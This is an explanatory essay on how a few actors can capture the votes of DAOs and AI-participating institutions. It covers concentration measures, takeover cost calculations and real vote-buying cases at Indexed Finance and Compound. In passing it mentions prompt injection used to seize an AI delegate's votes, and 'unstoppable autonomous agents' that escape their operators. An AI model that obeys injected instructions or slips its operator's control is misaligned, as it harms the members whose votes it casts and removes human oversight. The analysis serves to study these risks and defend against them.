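# Governance Capture in Institutions Where AI Takes Part: How a Few Actors Could Come to Control the Votes and the Agents

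## What governance capture is and where AI now takes part in governing

Governance capture means that a few actors reliably decide an institution's outcomes against the interests it exists to serve, while its formal rules stay in place. Members still vote and officers still count the votes, but the result no longer depends on most of them. Scholars first developed the idea for government agencies and the industries they regulate, but it applies to any body that makes collective decisions, such as a trade union, a pension fund or a company with shareholders.

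Some of these bodies have begun to let AI systems take part. An AI-participating institution is an organisation in which AI systems advise on, vote on or carry out collective decisions. Much of the evidence on how capture could work in them comes from decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. Their members vote with tokens on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers keep in agreement), and code often executes their decisions. DAO votes are generally public, which makes them easy to study. DAOs also manage real money. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) puts the treasuries of the major ones at more than $8 billion.

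### What counts as capture

The term governance capture adapts an older one, regulatory capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) applies the older term where regulation moves "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and toward that of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Governance capture also involves decisions that repeatedly move away from the public interest, but it doesn't require intent, because an outsider can often tell from the vote count who decides in a voting body without knowing what they intended.

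Carpenter and Moss had a good reason for their stricter rule, though. An industry may benefit from a regulation through drift, coincidence or a mistake, or because a regulation that serves the public happens to serve the industry too. Likewise, a member who gains from a vote has not captured anything unless votes the member cast or controlled decided the outcome.

Carpenter and Moss also say that anyone who alleges capture should set out an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. A fund's charter may specify whose interests count. If it does not, the accuser has to write down an account and defend it. Suggestive stories are not enough. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the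 law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, since the railroads could make the commission useful to themselves. Carpenter and Moss point out that this letter, which later writers repeatedly quoted as proof of capture, proves only that one interested observer predicted it.

Ordinary influence differs from capture, and much of it is healthy, though no sharp line divides the two. A member who wins a vote by persuading others has exercised influence, and may well lose the next few votes. At a panel reported in The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured*, Carpenter said that capture is "not a binary situation" and can be weak or strong. In his and Moss's terms, weak capture reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves the public better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to get rid of the regulation, or to replace both the policy and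 the agency. The same scale applies to a DAO, whose members have reason to repair its rules if capture is weak but may do better to withdraw their money if it is strong.

A majority that keeps winning is a harder case. In a club where each member has one vote, sixty members who outvote forty every month are normally just governing. But most DAOs use token-weighted voting, where each token carries one vote, so one person with more than half the tokens is a majority. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) presents the case for this rule, which is that token holders have their own money at stake, and this ought to make them vote for the organisation's long-term success. It also gives a counterexample, in which a trader can bet on a fall in the token's price and then vote for a decision that causes the fall.

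Whether a token majority amounts to capture depends on whom the organisation exists to serve. Someone who owns most of the tokens and votes to raise their value has not captured an organisation that exists purely for token holders in proportion to their holdings. But if the organisation also promises to serve users or small holders, the same person can capture it without breaking any rules.

Capture by people also differs from an AI system pursuing its own aims. In their survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining the two technologies. Such an agent has, in effect, lost its operator, the person or organisation that runs it and can change its instructions or switch it off. In governance capture, someone still controls the agent, though not necessarily its rightful operator. Balietti and colleagues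 warn of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that an agent will treat as an instruction. An attacker who controls an agent's votes this way has captured them. Checking who could still change the agent's vote helps tell the two cases apart.

### Where the idea comes from

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. Businesses can profit from the state's power to coerce. A government can pay them subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. For example, when trucks began to take freight from the railroads, Texas and Louisiana set a 7,000-pound payload limit for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroads, but let trucks that served only one station carry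 14,000 pounds.

Stigler thought voters would reject policies like the oil import quotas, which cost Americans $5 billion a year or more, if they could vote on them directly and knew the facts. But voting on every such issue would be far too much work for each citizen, so citizens leave wide discretion to representatives, whom an industry can then court.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why an industry organizes to influence rules and the public does not. In a large group, each member gains little from the group's success and gets that benefit whether or not they help, so most leave the work to others. This is less of a problem in a small group whose members each have a lot at stake. If a bill would earn ten firms a million dollars each and cost a million customers ten dollars each, the firms will hire a lawyer and most of the customers won't read the bill. Similarly, a DAO member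 with a few hundred dollars in tokens has little reason to read a long technical proposal.

Stigler overstated his case. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that some of his language exaggerates the power of business, and that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Within a few years of its publication, the United States was deregulating airlines and trucking, which fitted badly with a theory that regulation protects incumbents. Stigler also found that states with longer rail hauls allowed heavier trucks, and inferred that railroads lobbied less where trucks competed with them less. But thinly populated states might have both long rail hauls and less to fear from heavy trucks, which could also explain the pattern.

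Stigler described pressure from outside an organisation, while the sociologist Robert Michels described how its own leaders escape the control of its members, in *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book on political parties. In the early days of the Italian farm workers' movement, a representative needed written authority signed by every member to open wage talks. As such organisations grew and their work became specialised, members passed it to salaried officials and made do with summary reports. The members' control over the leaders became "purely fictitious", Michels wrote, although nobody had made any special change in the rules. The definition of governance capture includes its last clause because intact rules are poor evidence that members are still in charge.

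Michels thought this drift was inescapable in any solidly built organisation. Carpenter and Moss report that in the mostly American agencies their volume covers, various limits and checks kept capture far from complete. Agencies are not parties, so this finding does not refute Michels, but it is a reason to look for degrees of capture and for the arrangements that limit it.

### How a DAO decides

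A DAO hands to code much of what Michels's officials did. The code takes the form of smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that apply the organisation's rules automatically. Most major DAOs follow a pattern from Governor Bravo, the voting software of the lending service Compound. Bennett and colleagues set out its phases, and Han, Lee and Li (2025), in *A Review of DAO Governance*, add detail on how individual DAOs vary them. A decision usually runs like this:

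1. Token holders settle who will use their votes. A holder can vote personally or pass the voting power to a delegate, someone who votes with the voting power that others have assigned to them. The holder keeps the tokens either way.
2. Somebody makes a proposal. It normally goes up on a forum first, where other members comment and the sponsor is often free to ignore them. A formal proposal may need a minimum backing, which at the token exchange Uniswap is 2.5 million tokens. It contains the code that will run if it passes.
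3. The system takes a snapshot of balances, a record of who holds how many tokens and who has delegated to whom. Tokens that change hands afterwards bring the buyer no votes on that proposal.
4. Voting opens, usually for several days. Members vote for, against or abstain, and everyone can watch the votes arrive.
5. The result has to meet the quorum, the minimum participation for a valid decision. The exchange Bancor sets it at 20% for proposals on certain fees and 35% for those on governance, while the lending service MakerDAO has required none.
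6. A proposal that has passed enters a timelock, a compulsory delay between a vote and its execution.
7. The smart contract executes the decision, for example by paying money out of the treasury or changing a fee.

In the standard pattern that Bennett and colleagues describe, the snapshot of voting power comes some time after the proposal. But Han and colleagues find that DAOs typically fix voting power when the sponsor creates the proposal. A delay lets someone read a formal proposal and still buy tokens in time to vote on it.

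Many DAOs depart from this sequence by voting off the blockchain, on a platform called Snapshot, where voters pay no transaction fee. Trusted people may then have to carry out the result. Allen and colleagues add that many DAOs have security councils, small groups of key holders who can overturn a vote if they suspect fraud or capture. This safeguard also gives a few people power over everyone's votes.

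Han and colleagues compare DAO voting with shareholder voting in detail. One difference that bears directly on capture is that a successful DAO proposal can move the DAO's money by itself, whereas proposals from American shareholders are usually advisory, and a board can decline to act on one that passes.

Turnout, the share of all possible votes that members cast, is low in DAOs. Bennett and colleagues put it at about 5% of circulating tokens. A large holder, called a whale in the DAO literature, is a participant with enough stake to sway results alone or with a few others. Lower turnout reduces the stake needed to do this.

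### Adviser, voter, executor

An AI system can play three roles in this procedure. As an adviser, it informs the people who decide. Balietti and colleagues describe agents that monitor a DAO and alert a member when a proposal touches the member's interests. The member still casts the vote, but if they follow the advice without reading the proposal, whoever controls the adviser in effect controls that vote.

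An AI system acting as a voter is an AI delegate, an agent authorised to vote on behalf of a person or organisation. Balietti and colleagues imagine members setting their preferences in advance and letting the agent vote accordingly, "even on Sunday night or during summer holiday". This could raise turnout considerably, but it could also leave old instructions in force for years. A person who trusts the agent too much may stop following the organisation and never tell the agent that circumstances or their own views have changed.

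An executor carries out decisions. Balietti and colleagues give the example of Ailve DAO, a project that attempts to put one AI agent in charge of the whole process. The agent analyses proposals, manages the voting, can control the results and pays out funds automatically. Ailve therefore combines all three roles in one system, and whoever controls its agent would have little need to win a vote.

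The software for these roles varies in how much it lets an agent do. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) reviewed 317 works and sorted the ways of connecting an agent to a blockchain into five patterns. In the two most cautious, an agent only reads and analyses data, or prepares a transaction for someone else to approve. In the next two, it executes transactions under delegated authority or signs them itself. In the fifth, several agents work together. Signing needs the closest attention because whoever can use the private key controls the assets behind it, and a completed transaction, unlike bad advice, cannot be reconsidered.

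Allen and colleagues judged in August 2026 that AI and crypto were still in the very early stages of meaningful integration. There is therefore much more evidence about how humans vote in DAOs than about how AI does, and conclusions about AI delegates often have to start from what large holders and human delegates have already done.

### What a few actors could concentrate

Stake, meaning the tokens, shares or contributions that give a participant votes, is the most direct source of control. Under token-weighted voting, a participant with more tokens has more votes. A larger stake also makes it easier to reach the threshold for making proposals and to meet a quorum where one is required.

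Compute, the hardware and time needed to train and run AI systems, gives its suppliers influence without giving them votes. An AI delegate cannot work without a model and a machine to run it on, so those who supply them can set prices and conditions or withdraw the service. Balietti and colleagues observe that the training of the largest models is already concentrated among a few actors because the infrastructure costs billions of dollars. Several AI companies have themselves been exposed to this kind of pressure. They adopted unusual corporate structures to protect a social purpose, but Allen and colleagues report that these structures have proved vulnerable to large stakeholders who control necessary infrastructure, such as compute, and want profits put first.

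The third resource is the capacity to run many agents at once, which takes software, accounts and money. An operator with this capacity can offer AI delegates to thousands of small holders and so gather votes without owning the tokens behind them. The same operator could fill a forum with comments that seem to come from many people. When one actor poses as many participants to gain influence, it is called a Sybil attack. Bennett and colleagues stress that opening new accounts on a public blockchain costs nothing. Splitting a holding among a hundred accounts adds no votes under token-weighted voting, but it increases influence where a rule counts accounts or gives small holdings extra weight.

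A model provider, the company or project whose AI model an agent runs on, may be separate from the agent's operator and may have no stake. This makes it harder to tell who controls the votes in AI-participating institutions than in ordinary DAOs. The ledger shows how many tokens voted and from which accounts, but not whether one operator runs fifty of those accounts or which model produced their votes.

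### An example fund

The numerical examples here use a small fictional fund, a DAO with token-weighted voting that exists to serve all its token holders. AI delegates now cast most of its small holders' votes, and many of those delegates run on the same provider's model.

| Feature of the fund | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tokens in existence | 100 million, at $1 each |
| Treasury | $30 million |
| Votes cast on a usual proposal | 10 million |
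| Votes of the largest voter | 2.5 million |
| Votes of the second-largest voter | 1.8 million |
| Votes of the third-largest voter | 1.2 million |
| Votes of about 3,000 small holders together | 4.5 million |
| Small holders' votes that AI delegates cast | 3.5 million |
| AI delegates' votes that depend on one provider's model | 2.6 million |

The treasury is the money that a vote can spend. The token price is what a newcomer pays for each vote on the open market.

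## Measuring who decides the votes

In the example fund, the three largest voters cast 5.5 million of the 10 million votes on a typical proposal, so they win whenever they agree. But they own only 5.5% of all tokens, so someone who saw only a list of token holders could easily think that no small group was in charge. How concentrated an institution looks depends on whether one counts tokens, votes or people, and on the formula that turns the count into a single figure.

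### Measures of concentration

The simplest figure is the share of tokens that the largest holders own. Born, Gati and colleagues, in *Who to regulate?*, a working paper that the European Central Bank published in 2026, worked it out for four organisations in decentralised finance, where smart contracts provide financial services. They are MakerDAO, Uniswap, the lending service Aave, and Ampleforth, which issues a currency token whose supply adjusts to its price. These were the shares in October 2022:

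| Organisation | Addresses with tokens | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aave | 122,052 | 49% | 60% | 86% |
| Ampleforth | 25,885 | 57% | 68% | 94% |
| MakerDAO | 87,838 | 36% | 45% | 82% |
| Uniswap | 324,704 | 47% | 53% | 85% |

By May 2023 none of these shares had moved by more than five percentage points.

Some of these large holders may never vote. Uniswap's own addresses held 43% of its tokens, and Born and colleagues could not tell whether those tokens belonged to the founders and developers or to the treasury. Centralised exchanges held 16% of Aave's tokens and 19% of Ampleforth's, partly on behalf of customers. If a treasury or an exchange doesn't vote with its tokens, the top holders' share overstates the danger of capture. But such tokens should not be excluded automatically, because Aave's top voter in December 2022 was one of its own reserve contracts.

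The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, measures how unequally tokens are spread across all holders. It is 0 if everyone holds the same amount and approaches 1 if one of many holders has nearly everything. It ignores the number of holders, so a DAO owned equally by two people scores 0. Adding thousands of nearly empty accounts raises the coefficient without changing who can win a vote. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists seven DAOs, six of which have a Gini coefficient of 0.97 or more, so the coefficient hardly distinguishes those six.

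The Nakamoto coefficient bears more directly on capture. It is the smallest number of participants who together control more than half of the votes. The fund's two largest voters have 4.3 million of the 10 million votes cast, and the third brings the total to 5.5 million, so the fund's coefficient on votes cast is 3.

The result depends heavily on which accounts are counted. Fábrega and colleagues give Uniswap a coefficient of 28, but in Born and colleagues' data, ten holders are enough for a majority of its tokens. The two teams used different records from different dates. Splitting a holding across accounts also distorts the coefficient. If one person holds 51% of a DAO's votes in a single account, the coefficient is 1. If they spread those votes evenly over a hundred accounts, and everyone else's accounts are smaller, it rises to 99.

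Entropy measures how hard it would be to guess the owner of a token picked at random. Its usual form, Shannon entropy, is the sum of each holder's share times the base-2 logarithm of that share, with the sign reversed. Two equal holders give 1 bit, four give 2 bits and eight give 3. If the fund's 3,000 small holders all cast the same number of votes, the votes on a usual proposal have an entropy of about 7 bits, the same as 130 equal voters would give. This makes control look widely spread, although three people can control the fund, because the many small holders raise the entropy even where their votes have no effect on results.

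Two related formulas give large voters more weight. Min-entropy uses only the largest voter's share, and for the fund it is 2 bits, the same as for four equal voters. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers, is the sum of the squared shares. It is 1 if one voter casts every vote and about 0.11 for the fund, the same as for nine equal voters. The fund's votes are therefore equivalent to those of 130, nine or four people, depending on the formula.

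### Why a share of the votes is not a share of the power

Suppose three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The members with 49 votes and 1 vote can each win only with the help of the member with 50, so they have equal power over the outcome.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, expresses this as a number. To calculate it, one lists every combination of members that could pass a proposal and counts how often each member is critical, meaning the combination would lose without that member. Three combinations win here: 50 with 49, 50 with 1, and all three members together. The largest member is critical in all of them. The member with 49 votes is critical only in the first, because in the full group the other two still have 51 votes without it. The member with 1 vote is critical only in the second. The largest member therefore has three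 of the five critical positions and the others have one each, so the index divides power 60%, 20% and 20%.

In the fund, a proposal needs more than 5 million votes. If the small holders always vote together, they have 4.5 million votes and need the support of only one of the three large voters to win. They then have half the power, and each large voter has a sixth, even though the largest casts more than twice as many votes as the smallest of the three.

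The outcome is very different if each small holder decides independently, as if by tossing a coin. The 3,000 small holders then split almost evenly, with about 2.25 million votes on each side. If the largest voter opposes the other two large voters, it loses by about 4.75 million votes to 5.25 million. Whichever side has two of the three large voters wins practically every time, so the small holders almost never affect the result, even though they cast 45% of the votes.

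The index treats all combinations of members as equally likely, including those of members who would never agree on anything. Real members don't vote at random, so the index is a guide to what the rules make possible. For the fund, it shows that the small holders' influence depends less on how many votes they have than on whether they vote the same way, for example because they share an interest or because their AI delegates run on the same model.

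### How absent voters make large holders stronger

Fábrega and colleagues give an example of how low turnout gives large holders more power. In it, half of all tokens vote, including all those of the large holders, and the other voters favour a proposal by two to one. If the large holders have 12.5% of all tokens, the other voters have 37.5%, with 25% for and 12.5% against. The large holders can then tie the vote at 25% each by voting "no". If they have more than 12.5%, they can defeat a proposal that two thirds of the other voters support.

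The stake needed to block a proposal in this way is

turnout × (2s − 1) / 2s,

where s is the share of the other voters who say yes. With s at two thirds, the answer is always a quarter of the turnout. The fund's turnout is 10%, so 2.5 million tokens are enough for a tie, and a tie defeats a proposal that needs more than half of the votes. The fund's largest voter has exactly that many.

Such turnout is normal. Average participation in the seven DAOs that Fábrega and colleagues studied ranges from 0.7% at Aave to about 20% at Optimism, which governs a blockchain network. If turnout were 5%, the figure Bennett and colleagues report for DAOs in general, the blocking stake in the example would be 1.25% of all tokens.

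The number of voters can also be very small. Han, Lee and Li, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, analysed votes in 570 DAOs on the voting platform Snapshot between July 2020 and September 2024. They averaged the proposals that closed in each DAO each week, and the median of these weekly averages was 28 voters per proposal. The three largest voters cast 67.6% of the votes on average, and at least 47.6% in three quarters of the weekly averages. By this standard the fund, whose top three voters cast 55%, is less concentrated than most.

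Fábrega and colleagues call the tokens that never vote an "inactivity whale". They argue that delegation makes a DAO less centralised by spreading these tokens' voting power among people who do vote, as long as no delegate gets too much of it.

A few delegates collect most of the delegated votes. Born and colleagues found that Uniswap's holders had delegated 27.3% of the tokens in circulation and that 18 top voters controlled 52% of those delegated votes. At MakerDAO, 10 voters had 66% of the delegated votes. At Ampleforth, where holders had delegated only 5% of the tokens, 20 voters had 96% of those votes.

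Many of these people are also hard to identify. Born and colleagues tried to identify the 68 top voters of the four organisations up to December 2022, most of them delegates. They searched for the voters' pseudonyms on Google, GitHub, social media and the organisations' own forums, and traced transfers between accounts, but could not identify 25 of the voters (37%). For the following five months, they could not identify 23 of the 50 top voters. The voters they identified were mostly private individuals and blockchain companies, along with student blockchain societies and venture capital firms.

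Some of the unidentified accounts may belong to the same person, or to someone already on the list. Merging two accounts can lower a Nakamoto coefficient but never raise it, so a coefficient calculated from accounts is an upper limit. The fund's true figure could be 2, or even 1.

### Grouping voters who act alike

Even if every account belonged to a different person, some of those people would want the same things. Fábrega and colleagues therefore propose measuring voting blocs, groups of voters whose interests or instructions make them vote alike, whether or not they coordinate. Their measure, voting-bloc entropy, adds up each bloc's tokens and calculates the entropy of the resulting distribution. If a large holder divides tokens among many accounts, the score stays the same, because the accounts share one owner's interests and fall into one bloc. Bribed voters likewise fall into the briber's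 bloc.

Nobody can observe interests directly, so the researchers estimate them from voting records:

1. They make a table with a row for each voter and a column for each proposal, and record how each voter voted or that they did not vote.
2. They calculate how far apart the rows are. Voters who made the same choices have a distance of zero.
3. A standard clustering method, K-means, sorts the voters into three groups, which roughly match the choices of yes, no and abstain.
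4. They add up the tokens in each group and calculate the entropy, usually min-entropy. Then they repeat the exercise over successive windows of ten proposals.

A min-entropy score can be converted back into the largest bloc's share of the tokens. A score of 1 means that bloc holds half the tokens, and a score of 0 means it holds all of them. The table converts the average scores this way.

| DAO | Average voting-bloc entropy | Largest bloc's share, from the score | Nakamoto coefficient |
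|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 0.99 | 50% | 20 |
| Arbitrum | 0.93 | 53% | 24 |
| Nouns DAO | 0.88 | 54% | 35 |
| Gitcoin | 0.85 | 55% | 16 |
| Uniswap | 0.74 | 60% | 28 |
| Decentraland | 0.60 | 66% | 6 |
| Aave | 0.54 | 69% | 9 |

Uniswap stands out because it would take 28 holders to make up a majority of its votes, yet a single bloc typically has about 60% of the tokens. In all seven DAOs, the largest bloc has about half of the tokens or more.

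These scores do not show that one faction runs each DAO. The method always looks for three groups, so the largest can never have less than a third. Members who rarely vote have similar records and can end up in a bloc together, so a low score may reflect absence rather than alliance. Fábrega and colleagues caution that the scores do not directly support comparisons between DAOs. The scores are more useful for following one DAO over time, where a sudden drop is a reason to look at which members have begun voting together.

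Fábrega and colleagues tested the measure on Uniswap, which votes on proposals twice. After the first vote, called a "temperature check", sponsors revise the proposal to win wider support, so the second vote should show more agreement. The average score did fall from 0.78 to 0.66, which corresponds to the largest bloc's share rising from about 58% to 63%. Measures based only on token holdings would have shown no change if the holdings stayed the same. The test confirms that the measure detects agreement, but members may agree because someone controls them or because the proposal has improved. A vote to repair a security flaw, for example, might be unanimous in a healthy DAO. The researchers suggest giving such proposals less weight or leaving them out.

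The practical version also has a weakness that the theory lacks. Because it relies on votes, an owner of many accounts could hide that the accounts form one bloc by making them vote differently on minor proposals.

### Whether concentration does harm

Large holders have a respectable defence. If a bad proposal wastes $1 million of the fund's treasury, the largest voter's share of the loss is $25,000, while a small holder with 1,500 tokens loses $15. By Olson's reasoning, only the large voter will spend a day reading the proposal. Researchers who study companies have long made a similar argument that large shareholders monitor managers when small ones do not.

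Han, Lee and Li doubt that this applies to DAOs, which generally have no managers to watch, so the main conflict is between large and small holders. If the wasted $1 million goes to a company that the largest voter owns, the voter loses $25,000 on its tokens but gains $1 million through the company. However, they also note that many prominent DAOs work alongside foundations and development teams. Those organisations do need watching, so the case for large holders still partly applies.

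Their model shows when a large holder would push through a harmful proposal. The proposal gives the holder a private benefit but makes the platform less valuable to its users, who all vote against it. The holder must therefore own enough tokens to win alone, normally half. Pushing the proposal through has two costs. First, the holder's original tokens lose value, and this loss grows with the original stake. Second, the holder has to buy the missing tokens and later sell a larger holding. This trading costs less the closer the original stake is to half, and its cost rises faster than the amount traded because large trades move the price.

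A simplified example shows how the costs combine. Suppose a platform is worth $100 million and the proposal would destroy a tenth of that. Suppose also that buying 1% of the tokens adds $10,000 in trading costs, and that these extra costs grow with the square of the amount bought. The example leaves out the cost of selling the tokens later.

| Original stake | Loss on original tokens | Cost of buying up to 50% | Private benefit needed |
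|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 million | $16 million | $17 million |
| 30% | $3 million | $4 million | $7 million |
| 45% | $4.5 million | $0.25 million | $4.75 million |
| 80% | $8 million | nothing | $8 million |

The holder with 45% is the most dangerous, because a private benefit of less than $5 million is enough to make the proposal worthwhile. Someone with 10% would have to buy too much, and someone with 80% would mostly harm their own investment. In the model, harm is most likely at intermediate stakes like this.

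To test this, Han, Lee and Li compared the concentration of votes in one week, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, with growth the next week in the value of the assets that users had deposited on the platform. More concentrated voting went with slower growth up to an index of 0.67, and with faster growth above that. They report that weekly growth was 3.9 percentage points lower when the index was one standard deviation higher. But that figure uses only the linear term of their equation, which describes DAOs with almost no concentration. For a DAO that starts at the average index of 0.32, the full equation gives a drop of about 1.2 points for the same increase.

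The data fit the model only loosely. In the model, the danger peaks at or below half of the tokens, the stake that wins alone. An index of 0.67 requires one voter to cast about four fifths of the votes. The two shares need not match, because the model deals with tokens held and the data with votes cast, but the data don't confirm the exact shape of the curve.

It is also uncertain whether concentration causes the slower growth. Small holders may leave a failing platform first, which would concentrate the remaining votes. Han, Lee and Li tried to address this by using airdrops, in which a DAO gives away tokens to current or potential users. Voting became less concentrated after airdrops, and the part of concentration predicted from airdrops, platform size and token price was similarly linked to slower growth. But DAOs often hold airdrops to attract users, so an airdrop could speed up growth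 for reasons unrelated to voting. The study also did not sort individual votes into harmful and harmless. Its results support treating concentration as a warning sign, but they do not show that captured votes slowed growth.

Two conditions appear to reduce the harm. The link between concentration and slow growth was weaker on larger platforms. This fits the model, because a large holder has more to lose when the platform is valuable. Growth was also higher where tokens were harder to trade without moving the price, but only when the top three voters had less than half of the votes. Once they have a majority, they don't need to buy more tokens, so expensive trading no longer protects others from them.

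Lock-ups showed the largest effect. Some DAOs require members to lock their tokens, in some cases for up to four years, and give more votes to those who lock them for longer. A large holder whose tokens are locked shares in the consequences of a harmful vote. DAOs with such rules grew 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points faster per week. Locked tokens can count as deposits and inflate this figure, but the number of users also grew faster, by 3.5 to 5.7 points. Even so, an extra 5.6% every week would make a platform about seventeen times larger after a year. No voting rule is likely to do that, so a temporary burst of growth around the time of the change is more plausible.

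## Pricing a takeover by buying, borrowing or bribing votes

Anyone with enough money can become a large holder in a token-weighted DAO. A takeover is profitable if control is worth more than the votes cost. Buying tokens costs the purchase price minus their resale price, borrowing them costs the interest, and bribing other holders costs the bribes.

### A takeover of the example fund

Suppose an outsider proposes to take the fund's whole $30 million treasury, and all 10 million votes usually cast go against the proposal. The outsider then needs just over 10 million tokens, which cost about $10 million at a constant price of $1. A less blatant proposal needs fewer tokens. If the votes usually cast split 6 million to 4 million, the losing side needs just over 2 million more tokens, which cost about $2 million.

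But large purchases push the token price up, and a successful attack pushes it down, because emptying the treasury removes 30 cents of assets per token and frightened holders sell. The table assumes that the price rises by 10 cents for every million tokens the attacker buys, and that the attacker later resells them at 35 cents on average.

| | Swinging a 6–4 vote | Outvoting 10 million votes |
|---|---|---|
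| Tokens needed (just over) | 2 million | 10 million |
| Cost at a constant $1 | $2 million | $10 million |
| Cost at a rising price | $2.2 million | $15 million |
| Money back from resale | $0.7 million | $3.5 million |
| Net cost | $1.5 million | $11.5 million |

The attacker who takes the treasury makes $18.5 million, and would still make $15 million if the tokens became worthless. The fund's largest voter could take the treasury for less. This voter already has 2.5 million votes against 7.5 million others, and so needs 5 million more tokens to match them. Those tokens cost a net $4.5 million, and the voter's original holding loses about $1.6 million in value, for a total of $6.1 million.

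The attack fails if too few tokens are for sale. The owners of 90 million of the fund's tokens don't vote, but some of them may be founders or exchanges that won't sell. If absent members turn up and cast another 5 million votes against the proposal, the attacker needs 15 million tokens, and the net cost rises from $11.5 million to $21 million.

Members need time to turn up and vote. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries. Eleven wait one to seven days before voting starts on a proposal, but eight let it start at once or almost at once. If the voting period has a fixed end, an attacker can also hold back votes until the last moment, so that opponents think they are winning and don't vote.

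The contents of the treasury also matter. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), compared the treasuries of 26 DAOs with the value of the tokens that holders had delegated for voting. The treasury was often worth more, but rarely without the DAO's own tokens, which would probably lose value in an attack. If the example fund's treasury consisted of 30 million of its own tokens, they would bring $10.5 million at 35 cents each, and the attack would lose money.

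The largest DAOs are expensive to buy. *Blockchain Governance* (2024) calculated that, for most past proposals on four large platforms, reversing the vote would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, assuming nobody else changed their vote. Bennett and colleagues put a Uniswap vote at about $300 million. But on the same four platforms, the top three or four holders could decide almost every vote, so an attacker might do better to approach them than to buy tokens. Open-market purchases are a greater danger to small DAOs, particularly those whose members have lost interest but whose treasuries are still valuable.

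### Buying votes

Indexed Finance, which managed portfolios of crypto tokens, was a DAO of this kind. Interest in it had declined after a hack in October 2021, but it still controlled various tokens. On 16 November 2023, according to Feichtinger and colleagues, an attacker took about ten hours to buy voting tokens, propose that the DAO hand over its assets, vote for the proposal and sell the voting tokens again. One of the founders called on members to vote against the proposal, and just enough of them did to defeat it. Anyone could also have cancelled it, because the attacker had sold early and fallen below the minimum stake for making proposals, but nobody did.

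Six days later, someone using a different account tried again with more tokens, and this time the opponents did not have enough votes. Their only defence was a proposal they had made the day before to lock the assets away permanently. The attacker had bought tokens too late to outvote it, and it would take effect before the attacker's proposal. Neither side wanted that, so they negotiated in messages attached to blockchain transactions, and the attacker was paid about $10,000 to withdraw. Bennett and colleagues write that the DAO had to burn its own treasury, but in Feichtinger and colleagues' more detailed account the threat was enough to bring about a settlement.

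Proposal 289 at Compound, the lending service, involved far more money and is harder to classify. A group called the Golden Boys, led by a trader known as Humpy, wanted the DAO to put 499,000 of its COMP tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment product the group had designed. An earlier attempt, which began on 15 July 2024, failed by 118,530 votes to 578,660, according to the voting site Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024). The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) reports that the group had amassed tokens on the open market, and that Proposal 289 passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Five wallets had delegated more than 228,000 COMP to the proposer, according to The Defiant's *Compound Governance Attack Reveals Inherent Vulnerabilities Of DAOs*.

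In two weeks, votes against had grown by about 55,000 and votes in favor by about 564,000. At roughly $48 a token, the winning votes were worth $33 million, more than the $24 million at stake. Buying them could still make sense, because the buyer keeps the tokens. COMP fell nearly 7% in the day after the vote, a loss of about $2.3 million on a $33 million holding.

The tokens the group stood to gain also carried votes. *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War* estimates that the group controlled 6% of all COMP and would have had 11%, or 1.1 million tokens, once the proposal took effect. It adds that no proposal had drawn a million votes towards its quorum since December 2022, and concludes that the Golden Boys had captured the DAO.

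Humpy denied that this was theft, because the money would go into an arrangement that allowed only certain actions. The proposal's text on Tally partly supports him. The group could invest or withdraw the tokens only after a Compound vote had opened the relevant phase. But the group itself would carry out the withdrawal, so Compound could not recall its tokens without the group's cooperation. One narrow win is not yet capture, but the additional 5% of the votes might well have given the group reliable control.

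Compound never carried out the decision. Within an hour of the vote, a delegate submitted a counter-proposal, timed so that the snapshot would come before the group could use the new tokens. The purchase did not get the Golden Boys the money, but it did get them a concession. They agreed to cancel Proposal 289 in return for a product that would pay COMP holders for staking their tokens, as reported in Unchained's *Compound Governance Attackers Agree to Cancel Proposal in Exchange for Staking Product*.

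Nobody knows how often people buy tokens just to win a vote. Balietti and colleagues cite research that found unusual trading before proposals and votes, trades large enough to change a result, and voters who held tokens only during a single proposal. These trades may be attacks, but a member who strongly supports a proposal might also buy more tokens to help it pass.

### Borrowing votes

A borrower avoids the loss that a buyer suffers when the price falls. At an interest rate of 10% a year, borrowing 10 million of the fund's tokens for a week would cost about $19,000. If the fund counts balances in a snapshot, the borrower needs the tokens only at that moment, and borrowing them for a day would cost less than $3,000. The borrower still has to provide collateral worth more than the tokens, but gets it back. The main obstacle is that lenders may not have 10 million tokens to lend.

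In early 2022 the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun appears to have borrowed a large number of MakerDAO tokens to sway a vote. Feichtinger and colleagues report that he returned them without voting after others noticed, and that a similar attempt at Compound failed a few days later. Public records helped the defenders by letting them see the tokens move.

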